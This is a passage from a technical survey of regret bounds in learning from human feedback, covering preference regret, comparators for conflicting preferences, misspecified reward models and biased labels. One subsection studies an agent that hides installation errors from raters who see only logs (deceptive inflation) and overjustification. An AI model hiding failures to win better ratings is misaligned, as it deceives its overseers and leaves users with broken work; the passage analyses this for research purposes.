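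Chen and colleagues introduced preference regret to avoid an exponential dependence on the reward range, R_max, which is the largest possible difference between two scores. Older proofs convert errors in win probabilities into errors in scores, and this conversion can multiply the errors by κ, which is about e^(R_max) here. Preference regret needs no conversion because it is already measured in units of probability.

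The table applies the measures to three ways of answering the help desk's customers, with η = 1. For preference regret, the opponent picks drafts at random.

| Loss per reply | Ordinary regret | KL-regularized regret | Temperature-zero regret | Preference regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π\*, from the correct scores | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice, from equal scores | 1 | 0.31 | 0, 1 or 2, depending on how ties break | 0.20 |

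Preference regret can be small despite a large loss in score when the opponent is poor. Against a response that scores 0, a response that scores 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that scores 10 wins 99.995%. Choosing the response that scores 5 over the one that scores 10 lowers the score by 5 points but adds less than 0.007 to preference regret.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by improving the opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, first trains a policy against the reference policy, then makes that policy the new opponent, and repeats this about R_max times. Each stage gains at least a constant number of points until the opponent is nearly as good as the learner. From then on, the comparisons fall on the steep part of the curve, and a lemma shows that the loss in points is at most 20 · R_max times the loss in win probability.

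The final theorem shows that the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, in ordinary score, after a number of comparisons of order d · R_max⁷ · log N / ε². This is polynomial in the reward range, but for a range of 10 points, R_max⁷ is ten million. The corresponding factor would be about 22,000 in an older bound that scales with e^(R_max) and 485 million in one that scales with e^(2R_max), so whether the new bound is an improvement at realistic ranges depends on the older bound used for comparison. The theorem also requires the KL penalty to shrink faster than 1/√T, so η must be well above 1,000 after a million rounds. That makes the regularization weak, whereas greedy sampling relies on strong regularization to be efficient.

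### Exploration bonuses

SE-POPO explores by adding a bonus to its training objective. The bonus favors policies that might do well on poorly understood responses. Wang and colleagues find that greedy sampling has a better guarantee than such bonuses when regularization is strong, and a worse one when it is weak. The form of the bonus matters too. One common type favors score functions under which the best regularized policy would have a high value. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that, with KL regularization, training with this bonus yields the same set of policies as training without it. For example, adding a constant to every score increases the bonus but changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the policy.

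Chen and colleagues used SE-POPO to train Llama-3-8B, an open language model, in three rounds, with a second 8-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. The tested version left out part of the theoretical bonus to run faster. They compared it with iterative direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or a bonus, and with XPO, which uses a bonus based on scores. On new prompts of the same kind as in training, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for DPO. The gap was wider on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, where the length-adjusted scores were 40.1, 38.2 and 36.1, in the same order.

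A further test shows how much a win rate can conceal. Chen and colleagues trained one model on pairs of its own responses and another on pairs in which the second response always came from the original model. After three rounds, they beat the original model 91.2% and 89.4% of the time. Their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table for this test has the two rewards the other way round, but its discussion and its main results fit the order given here.)

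Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose DEPO, a method that gives a larger bonus to comparisons unlike those already in the data. In the same Llama setup, DEPO scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 40.1 for their run of Chen and colleagues' method. They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, on comparisons based on how many test cases each program passed. DEPO raised its success rate on the medium problems of LiveCodeBench from 3.8% to 18.8%, while DPO reached 14.5%. Their bound on preference regret contains a factor exponential in the size of the scores, although this kind of regret was meant to remove that dependence.

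These experiments measure model quality after each round of training, not cumulative regret under any of the definitions. They are evidence that the methods train better models, but not that people received few bad responses during training.

### The probability floor for harmful responses

The formula for π\* also determines how many harmful responses a learner with zero KL-regularized regret may produce. Suppose all scores lie between −B and B. Then e^(ηr(a)) is at least e^(−ηB), and Z, as an average of such terms, is at most e^(ηB). Therefore

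π\*(a) ≥ e^(−2ηB) · π₀(a)

for every response that the reference policy can produce. Kang observes that KL-regularized training changes the weights of such responses without removing any of them. Summing over a set of harmful responses gives the same floor for the whole set.

If η = 1, B = 5 and the reference policy gives a harmful set a probability of 10⁻⁴, the floor is e^(−10) × 10⁻⁴, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. That is four to five harmful responses per billion. An assistant that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce one about every two days. The assistant would have no regret, because the optimal policy does the same.

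This figure is the most favorable case, because it requires the harmful responses to score −5 and nearly all others to score 5. If the other responses score about 0, Z is close to 1 and π\* produces about 670 harmful responses per billion.

Giving catastrophic responses a far lower score instead, such as −1,000, would mean the optimal policy practically never produces them, but B would also have to be 1,000. That would make the floor very low, and because the exponential factors in the greedy bounds are powers of 1 divided by the floor, the bounds would be too large to be useful. Greedy sampling needs no bonus because every response, harmful or good, stays common enough to learn about.

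### Lowering the floor

Doubling η to 2 lowers the floor in the example to about one harmful response in five trillion. It also raises e^(2ηB) from 22,000 to 485 million, which weakens any guarantee that contains this factor. The policy also relies more on the fitted scores, so if the reward model mistakenly gives a harmful response a high score, training can multiply that response's probability by as much as e^(2ηB). In practice, developers already use weak penalties. Zhang and colleagues tried values equivalent to η = 10, 33 and 100, and η = 33 did best, although the win rates on AlpacaEval prompts differed by less than one percentage point.

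A developer could filter the policy's output by blocking harmful responses and sampling again. If π\* gives the blocked responses a total probability of p, the identity above puts the KL-regularized regret of the filtered policy at −log(1 − p)/η per round. For a perfect filter in the example, this is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, so removing every harmful response increases the regret very slightly. A filter that also blocks 1% of the harmless responses π\* would produce adds about 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds, far more than a logarithmic rate allows.

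The developer can avoid this conflict by filtering the reference policy itself. Any policy that produced a blocked response would then incur an infinite penalty, so π\* assigns blocked responses zero probability, and the theorems apply to the responses that remain. Either way, the protection comes from the filter. The original problem remains for any harmful response the filter misses, and the regret bound does not limit how often that happens.

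In best-of-n selection, the system draws n responses from its policy and shows only the one that the fitted reward model scores highest. If the model always ranks harmful responses last, a person sees one only when all n draws are harmful. With four draws from the reference policy in the example, the probability of that falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶. But if the model ranks some harmful response first, the system shows that response whenever it appears among the draws, so a person is about four times as likely to see it as with a single draw.

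Best-of-n also moves the system away from π\*. When no two responses tie, selecting the best of n draws from π\* adds (log n − (n − 1)/n)/η of KL-regularized regret per round, or about 0.64 for n = 4 and η = 1. Regret therefore grows linearly even if the scores are perfect and every selection improves the answer. Temperature-zero regret suits this use better, but it compares the selected response with the top-ranked response overall, which may not be among the four drawn.

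## Which option counts as best when preferences conflict

A regret bound guarantees that a learner will come close to its comparator, but the comparator may be a poor choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice of comparator is rarely in question because the arm with the highest hidden score beats every other arm. But real preferences can be cyclic, and different people can want incompatible things. Several arms may then reasonably count as best, and an analyst has to pick one before defining regret.

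### Four kinds of winner

Suppose the help desk has four new drafts, and customers choose between them with these probabilities:

| Probability that the row wins | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no set of hidden scores fits the table.

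A Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm. There is none here, because each draft loses to at least one other.

A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other arms. A, B and C each beat two, so they tie. This count ignores margins, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a tiny change in a probability near one half can alter the ranking. If C beat A by only 51 to 49, a shift of two points would make A the sole winner.

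The Borda winner is the arm most likely to beat another arm picked at random. Here that is B, with a probability of 0.67, ahead of C with 0.57, A with 0.53 and D with 0.23.

A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of arms that wins at least half the time against any single arm. Von Neumann's theorem on zero-sum games guarantees that such a mixture exists. In this example it is 50% A, 25% B and 25% C, which wins exactly half its duels against each of those three arms and 72.5% against D. A has the largest share, although its Borda score is lower than that of B or C.

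If the help desk withdraws C, A beats both remaining drafts, so it is the Condorcet winner and the only Copeland winner, and the von Neumann mixture puts all its weight on A. The Borda winner is still B, with a score of 0.65 to A's 0.60, because B beats D far more often than A does. A learner with zero Borda regret would always send B, although 60% of customers would choose A over it. If the help desk also withdrew D, A would become the Borda winner, so the Borda ranking of A and B depends on whether D is available, even though D loses to both.

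Each type of winner has its own measure of regret. Borda regret adds up gaps in Borda score, and Copeland regret adds up gaps in the share of arms beaten. Von Neumann regret measures how far the best single arm, chosen in hindsight, would have come out ahead of all the arms the learner offered. It depends only on totals, so a learner could offer A for the first half of the rounds, B for the next quarter and C for the last, and finish with zero regret.

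### The price of giving up a common score

*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) lets the preference matrix change arbitrarily from round to round and measures regret against the arm with the highest total Borda score. Its algorithm has expected regret of at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on the order K^(1/3)T^(2/3). With ten arms and a million rounds, K^(1/3)T^(2/3) is about 21,500, whereas √(KT), the usual rate for ordinary bandits, is about 3,200.

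The lower bound holds even when preferences never change, because its hard case uses one fixed preference matrix. Half the arms are good and half are bad, and arms within the same half are evenly matched. Good arms beat bad ones with probability 0.9, except for one good arm that beats them with probability 0.9 + ε. To find that arm, the learner needs on the order of K/ε² duels between good and bad arms, each of which adds about 0.2 to its regret. If it gives up the search, its regret grows by on the order of ε in every round. With ε = (K/T)^(1/3), total regret is on the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) either way.

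The difficulty would disappear if the preferences all came from a single score for each arm. An arm that beat the bad arms more often would then have a higher score and would also beat the other good arms, so the learner could find it with little regret by comparing good arms with one another. Features alone do not help as much. In *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023) let d features determine the preference probabilities and still prove a lower bound of order d^(2/3)T^(2/3).

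Regret against other comparators can be lower. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, each choosing one arm of the duel and counting a defeat as a loss. The expected regret against any fixed arm is of order √(KT), even if preferences change adversarially. The bound holds for every fixed arm, so it also covers the von Neumann comparison. If preferences are stationary and a Condorcet winner exists, the regret grows only with log T. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of order √(KT) for the adversarial case, which holds even when one arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout.

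So dropping the assumption of a common score slows learning only for some comparators. An algorithm also cannot always keep regret low for two of them at once. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) proves that an algorithm with optimal Borda regret cannot also have Condorcet regret of order √T. The proof uses examples in which the same arm wins under both definitions.

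### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the von Neumann winner to language models. Two policies compete to produce the response that a person will prefer, and each incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its behavior. Because the game is symmetric, the two policies are identical at equilibrium, and their penalized win rate is one half. The learner's regret in a round is the amount by which its penalized win rate against the strongest opponent falls below one half.

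*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* obtains the rates described in the previous section for this objective. It represents each response as a list of d features and assumes that a matrix acting on two such lists determines the preference between the responses. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the result, and preferences can form cycles. The proof bounds a policy's shortfall by the squared error in the estimated matrix, and it works for any strongly convex penalty, such as KL. The regret covers only one of the two policies that supply responses, on the grounds that developers will deploy only that one.

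Many practical methods skip the preference model, much as DPO skips the reward model. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard such method can fail for a very long time because it rarely samples the responses that would reveal its mistakes. In the paper's example, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner stays a constant distance from equilibrium until it has collected more than about δ · e^(η/4)/4 samples, where 1/η is again the weight of the KL penalty. For δ = 0.05, that is about 275 samples at η = 40 and 900 million at η = 100.

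Searching for opponents that expose poorly learned parts of the game removes the exponential dependence. A second version of this method has regret of order log T but needs additional oracles, which are subroutines the theory assumes are available. Both results assume a form of realizability, in which a finite class of policies contains the equilibrium and nearly every intermediate update.

A Nash policy exists even when preferences form cycles, but its payoff is still the probability of winning a comparison. Someone who slightly prefers the other response therefore counts as one lost comparison, the same as someone whom the chosen response would ruin.

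### Pooled feedback from people who disagree

A win rate of 60% may mean that everyone leans slightly toward one response, or that 60% of people firmly want it and 40% firmly reject it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the person is.

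They prove that reward learning then follows the Borda rule. With unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate. This is because, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins, apart from a small regularization term, and responses with higher scores have more predicted wins. A reward model trained on the four drafts above would therefore put B first.

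Disagreement is harmless if it adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average utility, meaning the average benefit people get from a response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users might be 80% high-income. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives poorer students of information they depend on.

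The same thing can happen when the minority's loss is irreparable. Suppose a customer's device will not start, and the help desk has two replies. Short tells the customer to reset the device. Careful adds a step for saving the files first. Nine customers in ten have backups and find the extra step a nuisance, while the tenth would lose everything. All of them understand what each reply would do. (A later section covers raters who misjudge what they compare.) Each customer chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, with the utility gap multiplied by a sensitivity λ of 4.6:

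| Customers | Share | Utility of Short | Utility of Careful | Chance of choosing Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With backups | 90% | 1 | 0.94 | 57% |
| Without backups | 10% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 100% | 0.900 | 0.946 | 51.3% |

Careful has the higher average utility, but Short would win 90% of comparisons if customers always chose the reply that was better for them. With only two arms, the Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners are the same, so a learner that always sends Short has zero regret under all four definitions, even though one customer in ten loses every file.

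More data of the same kind would not correct this. If every customer had backups and preferred Short by 0.011, Short would also win 51.3% of the time, so a learner that gets one anonymous comparison from each customer cannot distinguish this population from the one in the table. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that gives each response a single fixed score can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

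A related effect appears in reward models trained on a dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on the pooled comparisons did so for 25.1%.

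Their alternative estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A response that some raters like and others strongly reject gets a wide range, and a cautious system can judge it by the low end. In one version, scoring responses by the bottom 1% of their range cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness. The method needed no record of which standard each rater had used.

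### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage that pooling can do. The distortion of a method is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose as in the help-desk example. If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

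(λ/2) · (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

even with unlimited data. At λ = 4.6, a person picks their worst possible response over their best 1% of the time, and the formula gives about 2.34.

The lower bound comes from a population in which disagreements cancel out. Suppose 10.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.05 from each of the others. Every response then wins half its duels against every other, so the comparisons contain no information. But the special response has 2.33 times the average utility of the rest, and a method that must guess among many responses will usually miss it.

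NLHF achieves the best possible distortion, and the proof is short. The logistic curve lies between two straight lines, which gives

(win rate of x over y) − 1/2 ≤ λ · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y))

where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(λ) − 1/2)/λ, or about 0.107 at λ = 4.6. A Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If x is the Nash policy and y is that best policy, the left side cannot be negative. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ, or 43%, of the best.

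Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees. Without a KL constraint, it follows the Borda rule, and its distortion at λ = 4.6 is at most about 5.5. With a constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in λ. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the other responses incorrectly, and the policy can realistically choose only among these other responses. The same applies to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

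Some people can suffer even when distortion is low. In the reset example, sending Short to everyone gives up only 5% in average utility, since 0.946/0.900 is 1.05. If the customers with backups got 0.06 from Short and 0 from Careful, they would make the same choices, but the ratio would be 1.85, so we cannot tell from comparisons which ratio is correct. In both cases, the customers without backups lose their files. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for aligning a model with a varied population.

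### Comparators for separate groups

Defenders of these methods can reply that every way of combining preferences has drawbacks. Sending Careful to everyone would inconvenience 90% of customers. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Raters can also gain influence by misreporting what they want, a known weakness of the Borda rule. On this view, outvoted minorities are a problem for any collective decision, and a developer who dislikes one comparator can choose another and prove a new bound.

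That is mathematically correct, but in the reset example, switching among the four winners does not change the outcome. Changing it requires information that pooled comparisons leave out, such as which customers have backups.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents GLHF, a method that learns one policy that can answer different people differently. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. For each group, the policy is measured against the best single mixture of responses for that group's members, and the distortion approaches the same optimal limit in every group at once. The amount of data required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share.

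A policy that knows each user's type can achieve much higher average utility than any fixed mixture of responses. If half of all users get a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from another, and the other half have the reverse preferences, no fixed mixture averages above 0.5, while a policy that knows each user's type averages 1. In a simulation based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF.

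The method needs each user's group memberships during both training and deployment. If the help desk cannot tell who has backups, grouping customers by age or country may not help. The guarantee is also loose for small groups. After a million customers, it ensures with 95% confidence that, among customers without backups, no fixed reply beats the policy's own by a margin of more than about 0.071, where the margin is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. These customers prefer Careful to Short by a margin of 0.98, so the trained policy could still send Short to about 7% of them. The guarantee does not limit how many lose their files during training.

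### What zero regret means under each comparator

| Comparator | What the learner with zero regret offers | Result in the reset example |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | The arm that beats every other, if there is one | Short for everyone |
| Copeland winner | Arms that beat as many others as any arm does | Short for everyone |
| Borda winner | The arm with the best average chance against the others | Short for everyone |
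| von Neumann winner | Arms that, taken together, no single arm would have beaten more than half the time | Short for everyone |
| Highest average utility | The arm with the greatest average benefit | Careful for everyone |
| Best response for each group | Replies that no fixed reply would beat within any named group | Short with backups, Careful without |

In the last row, the KL limit must be loose enough to allow a separate reply for each group. Maximizing average utility protects the customers without backups only because the extra step is a small nuisance to everyone else. If that step lowered the other customers' utility by 0.12 instead of 0.06, Short would have the higher average, and a learner with zero regret would again choose it, erasing the files of one customer in ten.

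## When the true preferences lie outside the model or the labels are biased

Most of the bounds so far depend on realizability, the assumption that the learner's function class contains the true function. If it doesn't, all the functions in the learner's confidence set can agree and still be wrong. More data then makes the learner more certain without making it more accurate. Even if the class does contain the true function, the guarantee can fail when the people who label the comparisons make systematic mistakes.

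### The cost of a wrong model class

In the worst case, a wrong model class makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, summarize the known results for linear bandits, in which the learner observes rewards directly. If the true rewards can differ from the best linear fit by up to ρ, LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, has regret of order ρT on some problems. On those problems, an error of 0.01 leads to regret of about 10,000 over a million rounds, and the average regret per round never falls to zero.

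KL regularization makes small errors much cheaper. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume that some function in the class comes within ζ of the true score for every prompt and every response. The comparator is still π\*, the optimal regularized policy under the true scores. Their algorithm fits scores by least squares and then raises each one by its statistical uncertainty plus ζ, so that, with high probability, no adjusted score is below the truth. It samples from the policy that would be optimal if the adjusted scores were correct. Their high-probability bound is

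regret = O( η · [ d · log(NT/δ) + T · ζ² ] )

where d is a version of the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate functions.

The error is squared because, as with greedy sampling, a round's regret is at most η times the average squared error of the scores in use. The part of that error due to ζ never shrinks, so the second term still grows in proportion to T, but at a much lower rate. With ζ = 0.01 and η = 1, it is about 100 after a million rounds.

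The pointwise condition is strict because ζ is the largest error on any response to any prompt. If every function in the class misjudges some response by at least 0.5, then ζ is at least 0.5, even if one of those functions is accurate to within 0.01 everywhere else. The second term is then 250,000 after a million rounds. When scores lie between 0 and 1, a learner that always uses the reference policy has a KL-regularized regret of at most η/8 per round, or 125,000 in total, so the bound would be larger than the regret from learning nothing.

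The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with a range of guesses and using a standard method to choose among them. They study numerical rewards and leave the extension to comparisons for future work.

### A budget for biased labels

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study errors in the labels. In each round, M sources compare the learner's output with the output of a fixed reference policy. The sources may be annotators, experts or automated evaluators. An ideal rater would prefer the learner's output with probability p\*, while source m prefers it with probability p_m. Each source can deviate from the ideal by a limited total amount, the deviation budget ω:

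sum over all T rounds of |p_m − p\*| ≤ ω

Regret here is preference regret, the drop in win rate against the reference policy, as the ideal rater would judge it. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for the number of features, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of

√(T/M) + ω

Here K is the number of rounds. The first term comes from random noise in the labels, which averages out over more sources, and the second comes from bias.

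Suppose every rater has a steady bias of one percentage point. Over a million rounds, ω is 10,000. The statistical term is 1,000 with one rater and 100 with 100 raters, but ω stays the same, so a hundred times as many labels lowers the bound by only about 8%. With 100 raters, bias is the larger term from about the hundredth round onward. Because ω grows in proportion to T here, regret is linear however many raters the developer hires. Sublinear regret requires the average deviation per round to go to zero.

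No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose one option beats the reference policy 51% of the time and another 50%, but every rater chooses a label by flipping a coin. The labels then deviate from the ideal by at most 0.01 per round, which keeps them within the budget of 10,000, but they contain no information about which option is better. Either option could be the better one, and in at least one of these two cases, any learner will on average choose the worse option in at least half the rounds and lose at least 5,000. Shi and colleagues combine this argument with a standard one for random noise to get a lower bound of order max(√(T/M), ω), which matches the upper bound.

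This simple form of the upper bound requires the learner to know how its actions change its environment. A chatbot that gives single responses meets this condition trivially. An agent that takes several steps in an unfamiliar environment must also learn how the environment responds, which adds a term of order √T to the bound. Extra raters do not reduce that term, because they all judge the same episode.

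A learner that ignores the bias can do much worse. Shi and colleagues consider an optimistic algorithm that pools all labels with equal weight and treats them as unbiased. On some problems, its regret is at least of order

min(ω√T, T)

With a million rounds, this reaches T once ω is 1,000, an average deviation of only 0.1 percentage points per round. The confidence set of such an algorithm allows for noise but not for bias, so a few misleading labels on a rarely tried option can exclude the truth from it. The algorithm may then keep choosing the wrong option for a very long time. This worst case requires deviations that respond to the learner's choices, and a steady bias may do less damage.

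The algorithm of Shi and colleagues gives less weight to labels on comparisons where its estimate is still uncertain, because a biased label there could move the fitted function furthest. In the proof, each label's harm is its deviation times the weighted error of the fit at that point. The weights keep this weighted error bounded, so the total harm is at most a constant times ω.

To set these weights, the developer must supply an upper bound on ω. If the true value is higher, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret is bounded only by the trivial limit of T. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M) as a default. With 100 raters and a million rounds, this default allows an average deviation of 0.01 percentage points, far below the bias in the example. The model also defines every departure from the ideal rater as an error, so it does not cover the legitimate disagreements described in the previous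 section.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Biases in opposite directions partly cancel when a developer averages the labels, but raters who all look at the same incomplete record are likely to make the same mistake, which averaging does not remove. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case. In its model, raters see partial observations, form a belief about what happened, and compare outcomes by their expected value under that belief.

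In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. It can add a command that discards error messages. The rater sees only a log, which contains nothing about CUDA if the agent hid an error or never attempted the installation.

To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose a successful installation is worth 4 points, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −3, because nobody knows to repair it. Not trying is worth 0. If the rater thinks the two explanations of a blank log equally likely, a blank log appears to be worth −1.5, which is better than a visible error. The rater then chooses a hidden failure over a visible one 62% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would do so 27% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed, the agent's options compare as follows:

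| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Attempt, hide errors | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Do not attempt | 0 | −1.5 |

Training on these ratings favors a policy that hides errors. That policy has no regret under the fitted scores but loses half a point per task under the true ones, or 500,000 points over a million tasks. The Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices perfectly, so realizability holds for the scores the learner is estimating, and no test of fit would reveal the problem.

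Each comparison between a hidden and a visible failure is off by 35 percentage points, which adds 0.35 to the deviation budget ω. If one comparison in a hundred were of this kind, ω would grow by about 3,500 over a million rounds, and extra raters reading the same logs would not reduce this growth.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the truly best one because raters overestimate it more. They call a second failure overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. For instance, an agent might print a long installation log that the user does not want, because the rater distrusts a silent installation.

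Lang and colleagues prove that one of these failures must occur whenever the record is a fixed function of what happened and training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. A policy's apparent value is its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the best one but is worse must therefore have a larger average overestimate or a smaller average underestimate than the best policy does. As evidence that such deception occurs in trained language models, they cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues.

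A developer who knows what raters believe when they see each record can build those beliefs into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where standard training chose the wrong policy, and the corrected method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because even perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs can leave the true scores undetermined. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to discard errors, so raters' comparisons determine only an average of the scores for the two cases. They prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores. But the developer still has to find out what raters believe, and beliefs can differ from person to person.

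### A small average error can hide a large loss

Suppose now that the labels are sound and the reward model scores well on a test set. The policy trained on it can still have high regret, because training changes which responses the system produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the error of a reward model r̂ by its average squared difference from the true score on responses from the reference policy:

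ε² = E_π₀[(r̂(a) − r\*(a))²]

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the harmful set a probability of 10⁻⁴. Suppose the true reward of these responses is −5 but the reward model scores them 5. Suppose also that the model scores all other responses correctly, and the best of them gets 4. Then ε² is 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01, so the root-mean-square error is 0.1 on a ten-point scale. A test on 1,000 responses from the reference policy would include no harmful response about 90% of the time. But a policy that maximizes the fitted score produces only harmful responses, each with a true reward 9 points below that of the best response.

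Coverage links the two measures. It is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over responses drawn from the policy π, and it is large when π often gives responses that the reference policy π₀ rarely gives. If π has coverage C, the average size of the reward model's error on π's responses is at most √(C · ε²). When a policy produces only responses from the harmful set, in the same proportions as the reference policy, C is 10⁴ and the bound is √(10⁴ × 0.01) = 10, which equals the model's actual error on those responses.

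Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can escape this dependence. For any C of at least 16 that is possible under the reference policy, and for any algorithm, there is a true score function and a comparator with coverage at most C such that the regret is at least

¼ · √(C · ε²)

The construction uses a reward model that gives every response a score of zero. If the algorithm moves far from the reference policy, the true scores can be low on exactly the responses it now favors, and it does worse than the reference policy. If it stays close, the true scores can be high on rare responses that it seldom produces, and it does worse than a policy that produces them more often. In both cases, the reward model's errors are on responses the reference policy rarely produces, so ε² stays small. With ε² = 0.01 and C = 10⁴, the unavoidable loss is 2.5 points.

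Best-of-n selection shows the effect in practice, because more draws make a rare, overrated response more likely to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that this can cause regret of order √(n · ε²). In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

Their alternative penalizes departures from the reference policy more heavily than KL regularization does, and its regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. It does not deteriorate in this way as the number of draws grows, but tuning it optimally requires knowing both C and ε². *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for reward models trained on data collected in advance. A pessimistic method, which rates uncertain responses low, needs good coverage of only the best policy, not every policy. But it requires a useful upper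 bound on the misspecification before learning begins, and the bound derived from the range of scores alone can be too crude.

An online learner has an advantage here because it collects comparisons on the responses it currently scores highest. If its model class contains the true preferences, these comparisons will correct the scores of harmful responses it had overrated. But if its users supply the comparisons, the learner has to show them harmful responses to make this correction.

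### Wrong models that do and do not find the best response

When the model class does not contain the true preferences, the fitted model also depends on which responses people compared. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this for DPO, which can represent only the scores that its language model can express as changes in its own probabilities.

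In their example, three responses called Best, Middle and Worst have true scores of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. Training starts from θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the average score is 2. Raising θ above zero makes Middle more likely and Best less likely.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between Middle and Worst. Middle wins 73% of them, and with η = 1, DPO fits this by setting θ to about 1. Middle's probability rises to 67%, Best's falls from 33% to 9%, and the average score drops to 1.85. The labels are unbiased and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, but training has made the policy worse. More comparisons in the same proportions would not change the result. If people had compared all three pairs equally often, θ would be about −0.43, Best's probability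 would be 48%, and the average score would be 2.17.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that RLHF with a separate reward model avoids this fall in average reward. They also propose a version of DPO with extra variables for the scores the policy cannot express. This version predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did in their tests on language models.

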